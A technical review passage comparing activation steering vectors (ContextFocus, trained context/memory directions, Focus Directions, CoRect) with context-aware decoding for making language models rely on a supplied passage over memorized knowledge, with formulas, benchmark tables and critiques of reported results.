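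In one example, the passage says Brian Niccol is the chief executive of Starbucks. Without the vector, Llama-3.1-8B replied that it was Kevin Johnson, "not Brian Niccol". With the vector, it answered "Brian Niccol". According to the published formula, the shift begins after the last token of the prompt. But the model predicts the first word of its answer from that last token, so a shift that began later could not have changed "Kevin" to "Brian". The software probably applies the shift at the last prompt token as well.

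### What the passage and the instruction each contribute

The two prompts differ in both the passage and the instruction. To separate their effects, Anand and colleagues built three vectors. With $h$ for the activations, $s$ for the instruction, $c$ for the passage and $q$ for the question, these are

$$v_{\text{context}} = h(c, q) - h(q), \qquad v_{\text{instruction}} = h(s, c, q) - h(c, q), \qquad v_{\text{combined}} = h(s, c, q) - h(q)$$

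ContextFocus uses the combined vector. The paper also tests a multiple-choice vector, made with a common method called contrastive activation addition. Each prompt offers two answers, one beginning "According to the context" and the other "Notwithstanding the context". The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, which selects one of the answers. The table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs on NQ-Swap that contain each answer.

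| Vector | Passage's answer | Memorized answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 22.8% |
| Context | 67.0% | 11.4% |
| Instruction | 64.0% | 18.1% |
| Multiple choice | 69.5% | 12.1% |
| Combined | 75.4% | 8.0% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that a vector should contrast the passage and the instruction jointly. However, the combined vector is the sum of the other two, because $h(c, q)$ cancels, and its gain of 19.9 points is nearly the sum of their gains, 11.5 and 8.5. The passage and the instruction may contribute separate effects, or the combined vector may do better because it is longer. Testing all the vectors at the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

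### Comparison with fine-tuning, COIECD and prompting

On ConFiQA, Anand and colleagues compared ContextFocus with COIECD, which contrasts only some tokens, and with ContextDPO, which fine-tunes the model to prefer faithful answers. They ran every method with an ordinary prompt and with Zhou and colleagues' opinion prompt, which presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained the passage's answer.

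| Model and method | QA | MR | MC | QA, opinion prompt | MR, opinion prompt | MC, opinion prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| + COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
| + ContextDPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 |
| + ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 66.3 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
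| + COIECD | 62.1 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 71.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| + ContextDPO | 72.9 | 42.2 | 32.9 | 77.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| + ContextFocus | 67.8 | 40.5 | 35.1 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.3 | 37.1 | 28.8 | 64.0 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| + ContextFocus | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.9 | 74.7 | 54.5 | 53.4 |

ContextFocus beat COIECD in all twelve comparisons. ContextDPO, a fine-tuning method, beat ContextFocus in nine of twelve, including all six with the opinion prompt. ContextDPO had an advantage here because it was trained on ConFiQA questions, whereas the ContextFocus vector came from NQ-Swap.

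The opinion prompt alone was about as good as steering. On single-fact questions, it doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score to 70.4%, within sampling error of the 70.9% that ContextFocus reached without it. On the multi-step questions (MR and MC), steering helped Llama-3.1-8B much more than the prompt did, but the prompt helped Mistral and the 70B model more than steering did. Combining the two was usually best, but on the multi-step questions the steered Llama-3.1-8B scored about 5 points lower with the opinion prompt than without it.

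More data doesn't improve the vector. Vectors built from 1,500 and 13,500 ConFiQA examples were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). But the source of the examples seems to matter. On single-fact questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the ConFiQA vectors reached only about 55%, compared with 70.9% for the NQ-Swap vector. This is odd, because the ConFiQA examples come from the same benchmark as the test questions and should suit them better. The gap may reflect some other difference in the setup.

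ContextFocus adds little computation at inference because the model still processes each token only once. Llama-3.1-8B took 1.25 seconds per answer with steering, 1.91 without it and 5.00 with COIECD. The steered model was slightly slower per token, but it finished sooner because its answers were half as long (15.6 tokens instead of 31.2). They were shorter partly because the steered model stops adding corrections such as "not a center". On Mistral, where steering barely shortened the answers, the times were nearly equal (1.18 and 1.16 seconds). Building the vector took 13 minutes on 1,500 examples, compared with more than five hours to fine-tune ContextDPO on its full training set.

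### Too strong a shift

Anand and colleagues varied the steering strength on 1,000 questions with Llama-3.1-8B. They label the results NQ-Swap in one place and ConFiQA in another, but the unsteered score matches the one for ConFiQA's single-fact questions. They count an output as looping if it repeats phrases of one to three tokens back to back too often.

| Strength $m$ | Passage's answer | Memorized answer | Memorization ratio | Looping outputs |
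|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 17.1% | 52.9% |

The score falls sharply at a strength of 3, before looping becomes common. One reason may be that the model stops too early. In the Starbucks example it wrote "Brian Nic", which counts as wrong because the scoring searches for the full name. The memorization ratio does not reflect this decline and is lowest at a strength of 3.

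In another example, the passage introduces the first Harry Potter book, and the question is about a prophecy in the fifth. The unsteered model recounted the prophecy from memory. At steering strengths of 1 and 2, it replied that the text didn't mention a prophecy, and at 3 it repeated "mother's" over and over. The vector may also make a model more likely to decline when the passage lacks the answer, which not all users would want.

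### A retest and the cost without a conflict

Anand and colleagues tested ContextFocus mainly on passages that contradict the model's memory. Lou and colleagues retested it in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026) on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found much smaller gains. On NQ-Swap, the share of answers that followed the passage rose by 5.4 to 7.4 points, compared with 19.9 in the original test. Stricter scoring may explain part of the difference, since Lou and colleagues did not count an output as following the passage if it also contained the memorized answer. They also kept only questions that the model could answer from memory.

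Their own vector is essentially ContextFocus's context vector with the sign reversed. They add it only at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where including the passage changes the direction of the activations most. This raised the NQ-Swap score by 19.3 points for Qwen3-8B but only 6.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly less than ContextFocus.

Such a vector might represent only the presence of a passage, not a choice between the passage and memory. To check, Lou and colleagues built two more vectors, one from passages that agreed with the model's memory and one from irrelevant passages. All three vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. On MemoTrap, the vector from conflicting passages raised the share of quotes that ended as instructed from 29.7% to 57.0%, while the other two reached 49.9% and 47.5%, so much of the effect there doesn't depend on a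 conflict. The conflict vector had a clearer advantage on the other three test sets, so conflict does seem to add to the effect.

Steering can also lower accuracy when nothing contradicts the model's memory. Lou and colleagues took questions that the model always answered correctly without a conflicting passage, then steered it toward context. Accuracy fell to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. Steering toward memory should have been harmless on these questions, but it also reduced accuracy, to between 80.8% and 98.0%. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from general disruption rather than a change in which source the model relies on.

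They then applied the NQ-Swap vector to more realistic tasks. Llama-3.1-8B gained most on RGB, a set of 100 questions with deliberately false retrieved documents, where its score rose from 62% to 82%, compared with 69% for ContextFocus. On six other tests, covering web search results, long conversations and instructions, Llama gained 0.4 to 4.7 points. It is hard to tell what produced these gains, because the paper's analysis of corrected answers uses positive strengths, which in its own notation push the model toward memory.

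### A single coordinate for context and memory

Both of these vectors come from averaging differences between prompts. Minder, Du and colleagues (*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, 2024) instead trained a direction to control whether a model answers from the context or from its own knowledge. They gave a model a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. They counted a pair of answers as correct only if the model answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second.

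They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could do this reliably, then used activation patching to find the layers where the instruction takes effect. They ran the model on both versions of a prompt, copied the attention output at the last token from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Copying the attention output at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer became visible in the activations only around layer 24, which suggests that the model first selects which source to use and then retrieves the answer.

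In layer 16, they trained a direction $u$ of length 1. Let $h_t$ be the residual stream for one instruction and $h_s$ for the other. The training replaces only the part of $h_t$ that lies along $u$:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t - (u \cdot h_t)\,u + (u \cdot h_s)\,u$$

and adjusts $u$ until this swap alone makes the model give the other answer. After training, the second run is no longer necessary. The method sets the coordinate along $u$ to a fixed number $k$:

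$$\tilde h = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + k\,u$$

with $k = 6$ for the context and $k = -6$ for memory. ContextFocus adds the same amount whatever the activation was before, so a model that already relies on the passage moves further still. Setting the coordinate always ends at the same value along $u$, which should reduce the risk of overshooting.

The fine-tuned model got 83% of the pairs right with the instruction removed and the coordinate set by hand, compared with 95% when given the instruction. The same direction, without retraining, gave 73% on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, much better than that model did with written instructions. The base model, which has no instruction training, scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B, but each model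 family needed its own direction.

The direction also worked on questions that take an extra step of reasoning and on arithmetic with redefined numbers, but the models did better when they could copy the answer from the context than when they had to work it out. This method also did less well in the retest by Lou and colleagues, where it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of memorized answers on NQ-Swap by 19.8 points but its share of passage answers by only 2.9.

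A single coordinate that rises with reliance on the passage and falls with reliance on memory also can't distinguish a model that uses both heavily from one that uses neither, because it has the same middle value in both cases. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, therefore trained two perpendicular directions, one for each source. They used the same three model families and examined both the models' answers and their explanations. When the passage contradicted memory, the final answer aligned more with the context direction, and when the two agreed, it aligned more with the memory direction. Explanations with invented content aligned strongly with memory, while faithful ones aligned more evenly with the two directions. One coordinate may be enough to settle a conflict between two short answers, but it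 poorly describes a longer answer that needs both sources.

### Directing attention to the relevant passage

Focus Directions act at an earlier stage, by changing how much attention the model pays to each part of the prompt. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can look at. The better a token's key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that token. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, add a trained vector to each:

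$$\text{score}(q, k) = \frac{(q + \alpha\, d_Q) \cdot (k + \alpha\, d_K)}{\sqrt{F}}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k$ is the key of one earlier token, $F$ is the length of these vectors and $\alpha$ is the strength. A softmax over all the tokens' scores gives each token its share of the attention. Training adjusts $d_Q$ and $d_K$ to maximize the head's attention to a passage that contains the answer.

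Multiplying out the top of the fraction gives

$$q \cdot k + \alpha\, d_Q \cdot k + \alpha\, q \cdot d_K + \alpha^2\, d_Q \cdot d_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every token the head can look at, so the softmax cancels them. As printed, then, only the query vector has any effect, and it gives each token a bonus that depends on that token's key. (The models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which the formula leaves out, so in practice the key vector may matter.)

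Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 20 documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. Just 37 of the model's 672 heads gave the document with the answer more than a tenth of their attention. Shifting the 20 heads that attended to it most raised exact match from 59.4% to 67.1% at $\alpha = 0.3$. At $\alpha = 1$ accuracy fell to 45.8%, because the heads also attended more to the wrong documents. Most of the extra attention was diverted from the first tokens of the prompt, which tend to receive a head's unused attention.

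When Zhu and colleagues specified which document was relevant and directly increased attention to it, accuracy reached 91.6%. The trained vectors achieved only about a quarter of that gain because they were applied without that information.

Results on HELMET, a collection of long-prompt tests, were mixed. Zhu and colleagues report that the method improved 34 of 48 combinations of model, task type and prompt length. But they tried four settings on each combination, two of which reduced attention to the context instead of increasing it. With four chances to beat the baseline, random variation alone could produce a similar number of improvements. They also suggest using the method for knowledge conflicts but did not test it on them, and finding the right document among 20 is a different problem from using a document that contradicts what the model learned in training.

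Increasing a model's overall reliance on context also helps little when two passages disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) finds that models favor whichever evidence comes first, and proposes an activation direction that counteracts this bias. The paper recommends this direction over a general context vector for questions that require weighing one passage against another.

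### How reliably steering vectors work

A steering vector that helps on average can still do harm on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of questions about its personality and attitudes. The vectors made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the test questions. In individual sets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

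They also built each vector from seven types of prompt, for example with or without an instruction or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type worked clearly better than the others. The success of steering depended more on the behavior being steered. Steering worked best when the differences between the two kinds of prompt pointed the same way across examples. When these differences are scattered, their average describes few of the individual examples.

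ContextFocus reports near-identical vectors from 1,500 and 13,500 examples. This shows that the average is stable, but an average can be stable even if the individual differences point in different directions. Braun and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough for a stable vector, although many of their vectors were unreliable. Anand and colleagues don't report how often steering turned a faithful answer into an unfaithful one.

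To explain individual failures, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts them by their activations before steering. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the concept, the activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 35%, the activations looked the same as in successful cases and the target word ranked second to fifth, so the shift may have been too weak.

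Results also vary between models. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to mention a misleading hint planted in the question. This tests a different kind of faithfulness, whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced it. Steering worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. Even there, the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on one set of exam questions and by 6 on another. Four ways of building the vector gave nearly the same results, and vectors from one dataset worked about as well on another. The effect of steering depended mostly on the questions it was used on.

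Transfer between tasks can be much worse. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studies conflicts in programming, where the prompt may describe a function differently from what the model learned. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model on code with directions from ordinary factual questions had an overall success rate of only 0.126. Success also depended on the task and on which source the direction was meant to favor. Lou and colleagues found transfer from factual questions to other tasks, but most of the gains were small, except on the false documents in RGB.

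### Steering compared with plain prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison with prompting. It tested whether different methods could make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. For each of 500 concepts, a language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, how well they followed the user's request and how fluent they were. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a failure on any of them lowers it sharply. The last column gives the same methods' accuracy at detecting a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

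| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean shift | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The mean shift and the probe direction detected concepts equally well, but the mean shift was more than twice as good at steering. This agrees with the earlier results on truth directions. Prompting scored far higher than both, rising from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the mean shift stayed near 0.24. Increasing the steering strength always made the answers less relevant to the user's request.

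Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of these results. They show that steering with sparse autoencoders, which had scored only 0.165, can come close to the LoRA score when researchers use labeled examples to select the features. But LoRA scored well below prompting.

Mentioning a topic is very easy to describe in a prompt, and it is a different task from treating a passage as true. The evidence on following context is more mixed. The opinion prompt matched or beat ContextFocus on many ConFiQA questions, but Minder and colleagues' direction worked much better than a written instruction on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the 70B model, adding ContextFocus to the opinion prompt gained another 10.7 points on single-fact questions but less than 3 on multi-step ones.

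## How an activation shift differs from an output contrast

Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the passage as it generates each answer. ContextFocus instead averages a similar difference between activations over other questions, then adds the resulting vector to the model's activations for every answer. The vector contains no information about the current passage, but it is added partway through the network, so later layers can still use information from the passage.

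### Both methods in one notation

Write $z(c,x)$ for the logits of the next token when the model sees passage $c$ and question $x$, and $z(x)$ for the logits with the question alone. To the first of these, CAD adds

$$\Delta z_{\text{CAD}} = \alpha\,\big[z(c,x) - z(x)\big]$$

This is exact, and the program computes it afresh for every token. A steering vector $v$, added at a middle layer with strength $\alpha$, changes the logits by roughly

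$$\Delta z_{\text{steer}} \approx \alpha\, J(c,x)\, v$$

Here $J$, the Jacobian, is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the residual stream. Each entry gives the rate at which that logit changes as that number changes. The vector is the same for every prompt, but $J$ is not, because the later layers are also processing the passage and the question. (After the first word, shifts to earlier answer tokens also have an effect, which the formula leaves out.)

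In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) write the row of $J$ for token $y$ as $w_y^\top\, \partial h_L / \partial h_l$. Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at the layer of the shift, $h_L$ is the final residual stream, and $w_y$ is the vector whose dot product with $h_L$ gives that token's logit. They then assume that the later layers pass a shift on unchanged, in which case the logit changes by $\alpha\, w_y \cdot v$ whatever the prompt.

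The approximation with $J$ is good only for small shifts, because the Jacobian changes as the activations move. *Activation Flow* (2026), which searches for vectors that produce chosen logits, therefore recalculates the Jacobian at every point. At its usual strength, ContextFocus moves the activations twice as far as the passage and instruction did on average, so the approximation is only rough at that strength.

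### When the two would coincide

Suppose the later layers were one fixed linear map $W$, so that $z = Wh$ for every prompt. A vector averaged over $n$ pairs of prompts would then change the logits by

$$\alpha W v = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[z(c_i,x_i) - z(x_i)\big]$$

The activation shift is the average of the contrasts that CAD would have computed on the training questions. On a new question, steering and CAD would give the same result if that question's contrast equaled the average.

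The average of many output contrasts would rarely match the contrast for a particular question. In the Argentina example, the document raises the log-odds of "Three" over "Two" by 2.55. An average over 1,500 questions with different answers would do little to raise "Three" and would mostly reflect what the contrasts share, such as how answers tend to begin. Still, the average has the smallest mean squared distance from the individual contrasts of any fixed vector. *First-Order Steering* (2026) relies on the same fact when it turns a fine-tuned change, whose effect depends on the input, into a fixed vector.

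*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified model with this kind of linear output, then compares it with real transformers, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it. The paper proves that if the shift applies to every token and grows without limit, the logits converge to those of the vector alone and no longer depend on the prompt. At a strength of 200, a vector for joy made words like "happiness" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens. By contrast, CAD's failures at extreme strengths still depend on the passage.

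### Two questions with different answers

In the Argentina question, "Three" trails "Two" by 0.22 in log-odds even with the document. In an invented second question with the two answers swapped, the document supports "Two", memory supports "Three", and "Two" trails by 0.22. Adding the same fixed amounts to the logits in both questions can't correct both answers, because the first needs "Three" to gain more than 0.22 on "Two" and the second needs the opposite. CAD corrects both because its contrast changes sign between them.

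A steering vector can do this only if $J(c,x)v$ also changes sign, which means that the later layers must turn the same shift into different logit changes. One way they might do so is by mixing two sets of logits:

$$z = g\, z_{\text{passage}} + (1-g)\, z_{\text{memory}}$$

In this toy model, one coordinate of the residual stream sets the weight $g$ on the passage. Raising $g$ by $\delta$ changes the logits by $\delta\,(z_{\text{passage}} - z_{\text{memory}})$. The shift in $g$ is the same for every question, but it favors "Three" in one case and "Two" in the other. If the model without a passage gives $z_{\text{memory}}$, CAD changes the logits in the same direction, but it multiplies $g$ by $1+\alpha$, while steering adds $\delta$ to it.

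Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B loads either the passage's answer or the memorized one, depending on the activation's coordinate along the direction they found. Besides switching the instruction, they copied activations between prompts with the same instruction but different answers. Neither kind of answer carried over unless they included layer 24, which is eight layers after the one where they set the coordinate. Across versions of the model, those that separated the two instructions more along the direction tended to follow them better, with a correlation of 0.91.

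Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide similar evidence from a different task in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward personas such as narcissism and asked whether it would make various statements. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, yet a single vector made matching answers more likely overall. A vector that only favored "Yes" would have made matching answers more likely for the first half but less likely for the second.

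A shared vector may not act as a switch. *Activation Flow* finds such a vector by solving a system of equations, with one equation for each controlled logit in each prompt. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers can satisfy up to 4,096 of these equations, provided the prompts' Jacobians are different enough. To first order, one vector could therefore correct thousands of particular answers without any general mechanism, but there would be no reason to expect it to work on a new question. ContextFocus's vectors do work on questions outside their training set, which suggests something more like a switch.

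This also helps explain why the layer matters. Near the output, little computation remains to make a shift's effect depend on the passage. If the later layers passed a shift on unchanged, as Ma and colleagues assume, the best shift of a given length for raising a token's logit would point along $w_y$, so every answer would need its own vector. ContextFocus's best layers were all in the first half of the network.

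### A passage that changes nothing

If a passage doesn't change the model's predictions, $z(c,x) - z(x)$ is zero and CAD has no effect at any strength, as Shi and colleagues note. CAD also has almost no effect on individual tokens that the model predicts equally well with or without the passage, such as "Musk" after "Elon". A fixed vector still shifts the activations in these cases, and even when the prompt contains no passage.

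Bigelow and colleagues describe this difference in terms of evidence. In their model, the log-odds of a behavior are the sum of a prior $b$, the evidence $E$ from the prompt and a term proportional to the steering strength $m$. CAD's formula can be put in the same terms:

| | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | $b + E$ |
| CAD | $b + (1+\alpha)E$ |
| Steering | $b + E + am$ |

CAD multiplies the evidence, whereas steering adds a constant $am$ regardless of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 examples of the persona as evidence, and their model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out measurements. The steering term was close to linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and leveled off outside that range. They fitted their model to averages over many prompts, so the effect on a single prompt may be far from constant.

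Acting everywhere has a cost. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, a small shift of strength $\alpha$ raises the average prediction loss by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ measures how unevenly the vector affects the tokens the model considers likely. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the cost. The reason is simple: the model in the theorem already predicts its training text as well as possible, so any change makes it worse. In real language models, they measured the loss on a million tokens of web text and found the same U-shaped curve around zero. The theorem doesn't rule out gains on a particular task, but it explains why a vector that helps with conflicts can do damage where there is no conflict.

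CAD's inaction isn't always an advantage, because the contrast is also zero when the model has failed to take in a contradiction.

### An irrelevant passage that changes the predictions

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the passage describes the Sydney Opera House. If the passage makes "Sydney" more likely, context-aware decoding (CAD) amplifies that increase. Ma and colleagues likewise note that subtracting logits often amplifies noise along with the correct answer.

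A fixed vector contains no information about Sydney, but it will also favor "Sydney" if it raises the weight on whatever the later layers have extracted from the passage. In the toy model, such a shift can do more harm than CAD. If a model correctly ignores most of the passage, so that $g$ is only 0.05, CAD at $\alpha = 1$ raises $g$ to 0.10, while a shift of 0.3 raises it to 0.35.

Real vectors contain more than a switch, so they may behave differently. In the Harry Potter example, ContextFocus made Llama decline to answer instead of picking something from the text. Declining would avoid "Sydney", but it would also rule out "Canberra".

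### A passage answer that barely registers

CAD can only multiply the passage's effect on the output, so it works poorly when that effect is small. In the toy model, suppose $z_{\text{passage}}$ favors the passage's answer by 5 in log-odds and $z_{\text{memory}}$ favors the memorized answer by 3. The passage's answer then leads by $8g - 3$. A negative number in the table means the memorized answer is more likely.

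| Weight $g$ on the passage | Ordinary decoding | CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | Shift, $\delta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.6 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −0.6 |

At $g = 0.3$ the two methods agree. At $g = 0.1$, context-aware decoding (CAD) would need an $\alpha$ above 2.75, where rare tokens become a serious problem. At $g = 0$, CAD can't succeed at any strength, but a somewhat larger activation shift could.

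Steering has this advantage only if the model's activations already encode the passage's answer. If no attention head has retrieved it, $z_{\text{passage}}$ contains nothing useful, and raising its weight won't help. Bigelow and colleagues similarly suggest that steering can't strengthen a concept the model doesn't represent.

Ma and colleagues tried to measure how often the correct answer is present inside the model but lost before the output. They took 500 knowledge conflicts from Natural Questions that the model got wrong, and applied the output matrix to the residual stream at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but not in the final prediction. In 128 of these, it ranked first until the last layer, so it probably still had a high logit at the output, where CAD could amplify it. In the other 154, it lost first place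 earlier, and a change inside the network has a better chance of preserving it. These numbers may be too optimistic, because with dozens of layers an answer has many chances to rank first at least once. Counting how often wrong names from the passage also ranked first would help in interpreting them.

Their method, CoRect, uses an output contrast to choose an activation shift for each token:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and on the instruction alone, without the passage or the question.
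2. Read off logits at each of the last few layers and find the tokens that the full prompt made most likely relative to the instruction.
3. From these, choose a target token $t$, favoring tokens that occur in the prompt and receive attention there.
4. In every layer where the MLP's output $u_l$ lowers the target's logit, add

$$\phi_l = -\alpha\, \frac{u_l \cdot w_t}{\lVert w_t \rVert^2}\, w_t$$

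At $\alpha = 1$ this exactly cancels the part of $u_l$ that works against the target, and a larger $\alpha$ promotes the target. Ma and colleagues state that the target's final logit is guaranteed to rise, but that guarantee depends on their assumption that later layers pass the shift on unchanged.

They also tried outputting the target token directly. In one case this produced "Ciff Richard", while the activation shift produced "Cliff Richard" because the model could still choose a better first token than the target. On NQ-Swap, CoRect scored about the same as CAD on two of the four models and higher on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. On unaltered Natural Questions, it scored higher than CAD on all four. Step 3 wouldn't protect against the Sydney passage, though, because the passage contains "Sydney".

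### How closely a fixed vector imitates a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a prompt's effect on a model's activations with the effect of steering. They had models write answers under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic. Then they ran the same answers through the model with and without the instruction and took the difference in activations at every token. CAD makes the same comparison at the output instead of inside the network.

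The instruction's effect varied widely from token to token. It was strong at the ends of sentences and where a sycophantic answer would diverge from a normal one, and nearly absent at many other tokens. CAD's contrast can vary in the same way, whereas a constant vector adds the same shift at every token.

They measured the mismatch by dividing the size of the error by the size of the prompt's own effect. A value of 0 means a perfect imitation, and 1 means the activations are no closer to the prompted ones than without steering. In Llama-3.2-3B, vectors added at layer 16 had errors above 1 at that layer, so they left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. In later layers, the error fell below 1. By layer 26, the effect of one such vector had begun to follow the prompt's pattern, strong on some tokens and weak on others. This supports the role of $J(c,x)$, since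 the later layers reshape a uniform shift according to the text they are processing. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the more general point that a fixed vector's effect depends on the activations it is added to and the computation that follows.

Heyman and Vandeputte then let the strength vary by token. Their method replaces $h$ with

$$h + \alpha\, \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\; v$$

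and trains $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the activations match those under the prompt. The table shows how strongly Llama-3.2-3B expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up), on a scale of 0 to 100. They adjusted each method's strength until a judge model rated the answers' coherence at 80 out of 100.

| Method | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 46.1 | – |
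| Trained constant vector | 79.3 | 98.9 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token | 91.1 | 98.6 |

When shifting one layer, varying the strength helped, but training the vector helped more. When shifting all layers, varying the strength made no difference. A method can therefore still work if its imitation in one layer is inaccurate, as long as the model or further shifts can correct the error.

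Formatting instructions were harder. Gemma-2 9B met 11.4% of them with neither the instruction in the prompt nor a vector, 13.4% with a trained constant vector in one layer, 66.1% with the best one-layer version that varied by token, and 85.7% with the instruction in the prompt. This is partly because some instructions contain a detail, such as whether to write two sections or three, and a single direction for "several sections" can't specify the number. The answer in a passage is also this kind of detail. ContextFocus avoids the problem by leaving the passage in the prompt, so its vector only has to make the model use the passage.

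Adding the one-layer vector while keeping the instruction in the prompt raised Gemma's score from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. Phi-3-mini's score rose from 72.5% to 89.8%, and its coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2. None of these tests involved a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism than for any particular gain in following context.

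### What each method requires

| | CAD | Fixed steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Data in advance | none | contrasting prompts or labeled answers |
| Access to the model | logits | activations, to read and to change |
| Model runs per new token | 2 | 1 |
| Extra memory | cache for a second prompt | one vector per shifted layer |
| Settings | strength, comparison prompt | strength, layer or heads |
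| To switch it off | set $\alpha = 0$ | stop adding the vector |

According to *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), almost all steering methods need contrasting examples, though these are usually easy to construct. Li and colleagues found ITI's heads and directions with about 40 questions, but each came with answers labeled true or false. ContextFocus uses known answers only to choose the layer. Both methods require repeating this work for each new model, whereas CAD works immediately on any model that exposes its logits. Zhang and colleagues list access to logits as a limitation of their own boosting method, because many commercial services don't provide it. Steering needs access to activations, which is a stricter requirement.

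CAD's second prompt adds more to running time than to memory use. A model caches keys and values for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. With a passage of 1,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 10, the main cache takes about 135 megabytes, while CAD's second cache, which omits the passage, takes only about 4. If the comparison prompt also contains a passage, as in factorized contrastive decoding, its cache is about as large as the main one. A steering vector for the same model takes 8 kilobytes. CoRect has the overhead of both methods, since it runs a second prompt and also reads and changes activations in many layers.

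Steering usually needs more tuning than CAD. CAD has default strengths of 0.5 and 1, while the right strength for a steering vector depends on the vector's length and layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect at an acceptable loss. In their analysis, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as the strength grows and then falls. The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt, so any single setting is a compromise. The same is true of CAD, because its formula also adds a multiple of fixed differences to each prompt's logits.

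Both methods leave the weights unchanged, so an application can turn them on or off for each request. The version of ITI with stored biases is an exception, because turning it off requires restoring the original biases. Reversing CAD by setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the passage's influence exactly, but reversing an activation shift by subtracting the steering vector does not.

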